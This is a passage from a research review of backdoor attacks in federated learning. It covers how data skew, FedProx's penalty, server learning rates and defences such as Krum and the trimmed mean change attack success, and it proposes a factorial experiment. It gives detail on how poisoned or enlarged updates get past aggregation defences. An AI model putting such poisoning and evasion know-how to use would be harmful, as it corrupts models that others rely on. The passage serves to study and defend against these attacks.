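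When the server uses a defence, SCAFFOLD sometimes does much worse than FedAvg and FedProx. On N-BaIoT, Multi-Krum held the Sybil attack to an ASR of 10.4% under FedAvg and 14.8% under FedProx, but 67.7% under SCAFFOLD. With FLAME, the figures were 4.9%, 4.7% and 59.9%. This could happen if the defence rejects malicious models but still accepts the corrections sent with them, though Lyu and colleagues do not say how their defences treated the corrections. On CIFAR-10, however, Multi-Krum worked about equally well under FedAvg and SCAFFOLD.

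### Skew and penalty strength under attack

None of these studies varies both μ and α while clients are under attack. Lyu and colleagues come closest, varying α on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for all ten of their algorithms, including FedProx, but only with the PFedBA attack. Its ASR stayed above 80% without a server defence and above 70% with one. Results for an attack this strong provide little evidence about whether FedProx changes the effect of skew on weaker attacks.

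Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested different values of μ on clients whose data differed, and separately ran a backdoor attack. Their model used simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines to predict how many operating cycles each engine had left before failure, and a second output flagged when failure was near. Each of four clients held data from 50 engines. Two clients' engines had one type of fault, and the other two clients' engines had either of two types.

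With honest clients only, FedProx worked best at μ = 0.1, the largest of the four values tried (0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1). FedAvg closed none of the gap in error between isolated training and training on pooled data. Its typical error was about 18 cycles, compared with 13.8 for pooled training. FedProx closed about 21% of the gap, and FedRep, which gives each client its own output layers, closed about 70%. This suggests that sharing a single set of output layers caused more of the lost accuracy than drift did.

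In the backdoor test, one of the four clients altered a temperature reading in 30% of its examples and labelled those engines healthy. Under FedAvg, the trigger suppressed 94.9% of the warnings the model should have given. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change by a statistically significant amount, although five runs were too few to rule out a small change.

Krum reduced the attack success rate by about a factor of ten, while FedRep alone gave no protection. Combining the two lowered the rate to 2.8% but slightly reduced accuracy.

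The attack tests compared four server rules (plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum) but did not include FedProx. The malicious client ran the standard training procedure on its altered data, so FedProx's penalty would have applied to it too. But it was one of four clients and took part in every round. If the penalty had shortened all four clients' updates by a similar factor, the attacker's share of the average would have stayed about the same.

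## Why the experiments disagree, and which tests would decide

Experiments on backdoors under skewed data usually differ in more than the skew. Dao and colleagues found that published attacks and defences used Dirichlet α values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and also differed in the number of attackers, share of poisoned data, learning rate and version of FedAvg. They also found errors in the official code of several attacks that inflated the reported performance. Several of these differences can change the attack success rate by more than skew does in most of the studies.

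### The malicious clients' own data

Skew can affect the malicious clients' data as well as the honest clients'. Zawad and colleagues found that skew weakened the backdoor and that the malicious clients' class mix strongly affected ASR. Lai and colleagues found that skew slightly strengthened the backdoor, in experiments where every malicious client aimed for the same model, trained on pooled data. Both results could hold if skew among honest clients helps the attacker but skew in the attacker's own data hinders the attack.

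Attacks also depend on whether the malicious clients share one dataset, a choice that most research ignores, according to Dao and colleagues.

A test would keep the honest clients' data fixed and give the malicious clients, in separate runs:

- different skewed datasets
- different balanced datasets
- copies of one balanced dataset

Comparing malicious clients that hold skewed data with ones that hold balanced data would measure how much unrepresentative data hinders the attack. Comparing malicious clients that hold different datasets with ones that hold copies of the same dataset would measure how much coordination helps. Each malicious client needs the same number of images in every comparison. If ten clients with 500 images each pooled their data, each would train on 5,000 images, and the test would mix the effect of coordination with that of extra data.

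### A fresh or a trained starting model

Dao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model without attackers for 2,000 rounds, reaching 74% clean accuracy, and started the attack in the next round. In the peer-to-peer tests by Syros and colleagues, by contrast, backdoor success peaked while clean accuracy was still very low.

A backdoor attack probably fares differently against a converged model than against a fresh one. Once training has converged, the honest clients' average update is close to zero, so it does little to counteract the malicious updates. In a fresh model, honest updates are large and may overwrite an early backdoor, but the model also has not yet learned the correct labels that would oppose the trigger. These studies do not run the same attack from both kinds of model, so they do not show which effect is larger.

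The round at which the attack starts can also distort a comparison of α values. Skew slows training, so if every attack starts at round 200, the model at α = 0.1 is further from convergence than the one at α = 0.9. A better test would be to save the model at several points in a clean run for each α, then launch the same attack from each saved model. Researchers could then compare models with equal accuracy as well as models trained for the same number of rounds.

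### How many malicious updates reach the server

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients together. Earlier work had reported that malicious clients who each planted a fragment of the trigger did better than a single attacker who planted the whole trigger. None of the 19 studies compared fragments with the whole trigger using the same number of attackers.

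The comparison used 875 training runs, mostly with 100 clients, ten per round, and α = 0.5. Increasing the number of malicious clients from one to four or 14 raised ASR in every seed, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points across settings. With the same tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a partial replication of the original experiment, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the ASR achieved by four attackers who sent one each. The number of poisoned updates therefore explained most of the reported advantage.

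Random selection can change how often the server picks a malicious client. In the tests of Qin and colleagues, the server would pick the single malicious client five times on average, but at most twice in about 11% of runs and at least eight times in about 12%. Two runs at different α could therefore differ in ASR only because the server picked the attacker several times as often in one of them.

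How malicious clients enter training can even reverse the ranking of defences. The table gives average ASR on CIFAR-10 for a fixed-pattern trigger in Dao and colleagues' tests. In one set-up, the server picks malicious clients at random over 300 rounds. In the other, all the malicious clients take part in a single round and scale up their updates.

| Server rule | Random selection over 300 rounds | One round, enlarged updates |
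|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median of each weight | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Enlarged updates are far from the honest ones, so the trimmed mean removes them. But they are close to each other, so Krum selects one of them.

To isolate the effect of skew, an experiment should fix which clients take part in each round and reuse that schedule for every α and μ. It should also report how many poisoned updates reached the server, since the malicious share of all clients does not determine this number.

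### Averaging weights and the server learning rate

Many servers apply only part of the average update:

new shared model = old shared model + server learning rate × average update.

A rate of 1 gives ordinary FedAvg. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate raised the ASR of a fixed-pattern attack while it was under way, but also made the backdoor fade sooner afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took hold more slowly and lasted longer. In the 2025 version of their benchmark, they recommended a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

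The earlier one-weight example shows the same trade-off. Nine honest clients return 0 and the attacker returns 10, so w moves towards 1. At a server rate of 1, w reaches 1 in one round and returns to 0 one round after the attacker leaves. At a rate of 0.1, w is only 0.65 after ten rounds of attack, but it is still 0.23 after ten more rounds without the attacker. A low rate therefore protects mainly against short attacks.

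A low server rate can also produce the same results as FedProx. In this example, a rate of 0.1 has exactly the same effect as μ = 9 if all ten clients apply the penalty. If the attacker ignores the penalty, FedProx settles at 5.26, while FedAvg with the low rate still settles at 1. A comparison of the two algorithms should therefore include FedAvg with a server rate that shortens updates about as much as the penalty does.

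The averaging weights matter most when skewed splits give clients different amounts of data. Qin and colleagues describe FedAvg with clients weighted by dataset size, whereas Dao and colleagues weight them equally. The local step counts that Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues report at α = 0.1 imply that the largest client had roughly 22 times as much data as the smallest. Under weighting by size, an attacker's influence would depend heavily on which clients it controlled. Giving every client the same number of images makes the two weightings identical. Otherwise, researchers can run the same split with both.

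### Fixed and optimised triggers

On CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, Dao and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 58.2% for a fixed pattern, 96.9% for A3FL's optimised trigger and 100% for IBA, which trains a separate network to generate its trigger. On handwritten characters, A3FL fell to 60.1%, below the fixed pattern's 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's drop to small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger.

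Faulty code can account for part of an optimised trigger's published advantage. Image programs usually rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, and most attacks add the trigger after rescaling, which no attacker could do with a real photograph. A3FL's official code also let poisoned pixels range from −2 to 2 instead of the valid 0 to 1, and correcting this weakened the attack considerably. Neurotoxin's evaluation used the same data to train and test the backdoor, and it measured only whether the model mistook images of one class for one other class.

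*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared triggers on IID and skewed data in networks without a server. Three of the 20 clients were malicious, and each client averaged its model with those of ten neighbours. The table averages the results over 13 defences.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | Traffic signs, IID | Traffic signs, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 22.8% | 32.5% | 20.6% | 37.6% |
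| A3FL | 37.9% | 51.3% | 28.5% | 52.7% |
| IBA | 79.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.3% |

Skew raised average ASR in all six comparisons, by 5 to 30 points. However, every client was running a defence, so much of the increase may have occurred because skew made the defences fail. A3FL's ASR on traffic signs rose from 4.9% to 85.1% with Multi-Krum but fell from 42.0% to 39.0% with the trimmed mean. The results therefore do not show that skew makes a backdoor easier to plant when clients average their models without a defence.

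Skew can affect an optimised trigger's success by changing both the model that learns the backdoor and the model used to design the trigger. Researchers could separate these effects by optimising one trigger in advance and using it at every α. They would also need to test the trigger on an unpoisoned model trained at each α, since some triggers work without poisoning.

### Attacks too strong or too weak to show an effect

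An attack with nearly 100% ASR is a poor test of the effects of α or μ. Suppose a model gives a triggered image the target label whenever the image's margin, the target class's score minus the highest other score, is positive. Suppose also that margins are normally distributed across images with a standard deviation of 1, and that a change in α or μ lowers every margin by 0.5.

| Average margin before the change | ASR before | ASR after | Difference, in points |
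|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.02% | −0.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | −19.1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | −4.4 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.98% | −0.02 |

The backdoor weakens by the same amount in every row, but ASR falls by 19 points in one row and hardly at all in others. Qin and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 100% at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the strongest attack in Lyu and colleagues' comparison exceeded 97% under both FedAvg and FedProx. Neither result rules out a substantial effect on the margins.

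Lian and colleagues hit this ceiling when they moved the trigger fragments to the corners of the image. On CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack, the fragments had a backdoor success rate 16.6 points higher than the whole trigger. On pictures of clothing, both versions exceeded 99% with the same network, so the test could not show which worked better.

The remedy is to weaken the attack, for example by poisoning fewer images, until ASR is near 50%. But tuning the attack for only one side of a comparison can bias the result. Lian and colleagues first set the length of malicious training to suit the whole trigger, and on small networks the fragments trailed it by up to 56.1 points. When each version used its own best length, the fragments led by 0.8 to 8.7 points. A test of FedAvg and FedProx should therefore compare ASR at several attack strengths.

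### When to measure ASR, and on which clients

The choice of success measure can also change which system looks safer. These are further CIFAR-10 results from Dao and colleagues for the fixed-pattern trigger with random selection. Norm clipping caps the size of each update.

| Server rule | Average ASR, last 30 attack rounds | Peak ASR | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
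| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |

The trimmed mean is the worst of the three during the attack but the best by a wide margin afterwards. Two studies of the same runs would therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reported only the average and the other only the lifespan.

The comparison of triggers also depended on when it was made. On CIFAR-10, closely spaced fragments did nearly as well as the whole trigger at the end of the attack, but Lian and colleagues found them 9.6 points behind 100 rounds later. Twelve of the 19 studies in their review do not measure ASR over any period after the attack, so they provide no evidence on whether the backdoor lasts.

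Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest ASR on any honest client, which can rise with skew even if the average ASR stays the same. Suppose ASR is normally distributed across 17 honest clients with a mean of 50%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the expected highest ASR is about 54%. If skew raises the standard deviation to 10 points, it is about 68%. This effect may explain some of the increases in the *BackDFL* table.

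Researchers could settle these differences without new training by publishing the ASR for every round, including the rounds after the attack, with both its average and its spread across clients.

### The same α with different numbers of clients

The value of α does not determine how much data each client has. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally gives each client 2,500 images when there are 20 clients and 50 when there are 1,000. For the three published values of α, the table gives the chance that a client has no images of the target class, assuming that α applies in full to each class.

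| α | 10 clients | 20 clients | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 22% | 31% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 9% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2% | 17% |

By this measure, α = 0.5 with 1,000 clients is about as difficult for an attacker as α = 0.2 with 100. The number of clients also changes how far local models drift, because clients with fewer images take fewer local steps. With five local epochs and batches of 32, as in the CIFAR-10 tests by Bouchiha and colleagues, a client with 2,500 images takes about 395 steps per round and one with 500 images takes about 80.

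A test of client count should keep the number of images and local steps per client constant, which means using less of the dataset when there are fewer clients. Papers could also report the class mixes their split produced, including how many target-class images each malicious client had.

### A factorial design

A factorial experiment runs every combination of several settings, so it can show whether the effect of one depends on another. *Bkd-FedGNN*, a benchmark for networks that classify graphs, covered 13 factors, including data distribution and the number of attackers, in 1,725 configurations. A smaller design would be enough to test how skew and the FedProx penalty affect backdoors.

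| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Honest clients' data | IID, α = 0.5, α = 0.1 |
| Malicious clients' data | different and skewed, different and balanced, one shared balanced set |
| Penalty | μ = 0 (FedAvg), 0.1, 1 |
| Malicious clients' response to the penalty | apply it, ignore it |

The malicious clients' data must not depend on the honest clients' α. At μ = 0 there is no penalty to ignore, so the last two factors give five combinations, and the whole table has 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 combinations.

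Each run could use 100 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each. Ten clients would be malicious, and the trigger would be a fixed patch. The server would pick ten clients per round and weight them equally. With 50 local steps at a learning rate of 0.05, and assuming a constant gradient, μ = 0.1 would shorten an update to 89% of its FedAvg length and μ = 1 to 37%. Setting μ = 0.01 would leave it at 99% and probably have no detectable effect. FedAvg with a server learning rate of 0.37 would control for the shorter updates at μ = 1, adding nine combinations for a total of 54.

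The systems being compared should have the same clean accuracy when the attack begins. Each system first trains without attackers until it reaches 60% accuracy, a level FedAvg can exceed at α = 0.1 in some published set-ups. The attack then runs for 100 rounds, followed by 100 rounds without attackers. A copy of each model, made just before the attack, continues training without poisoning to provide the baseline ASR and the accuracy expected without an attack.

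A drawback of matching accuracy is that, at 60%, a model trained on IID data may still be improving quickly while one trained at α = 0.1 may be close to its limit. The main FedAvg and μ = 1 comparisons should therefore also start from models whose accuracy has levelled off.

Pilot runs, excluded from the final results, would be used to choose two or three attack strengths that keep most ASRs between 20% and 80%. Within each seed, every combination would use the same initial weights, malicious clients and list of participants. Ten seeds would require 540 attacked runs per attack strength, plus 120 unpoisoned runs. With one attack strength, the total would be 660 runs, fewer than the 875 by Lian and colleagues.

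The main comparisons would be these.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| α = 0.1 and IID, with balanced malicious data and FedAvg | whether skew among honest clients alone helps or hinders the attacker |
| Skewed and balanced malicious data, at the same α | how much unrepresentative data handicap the attacker |
| Shared and different balanced malicious data | how much coordination helps |
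| μ = 1 and μ = 0, when attackers ignore the penalty | whether restraining only honest clients strengthens the backdoor |
| μ = 1 and μ = 0, when attackers apply the penalty | whether restraining everyone changes ASR |
| μ = 1, applied by all, and FedAvg with the lower server rate | whether FedProx does more than shorten updates |

Researchers could test whether FedProx changes the effect of skew by subtracting the IID result from the α = 0.1 result at each μ and comparing the two differences.

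Ten seeds would be enough to detect only fairly large effects. If the difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its mean is about ±7 points. The FedProx comparison subtracts one such difference from another, so its interval is about ±10 points if the two vary independently. Detecting an effect as small as the 3.4-point rise that Lai and colleagues found would take about 45 seeds, which would narrow the interval for a single difference to ±3 points.
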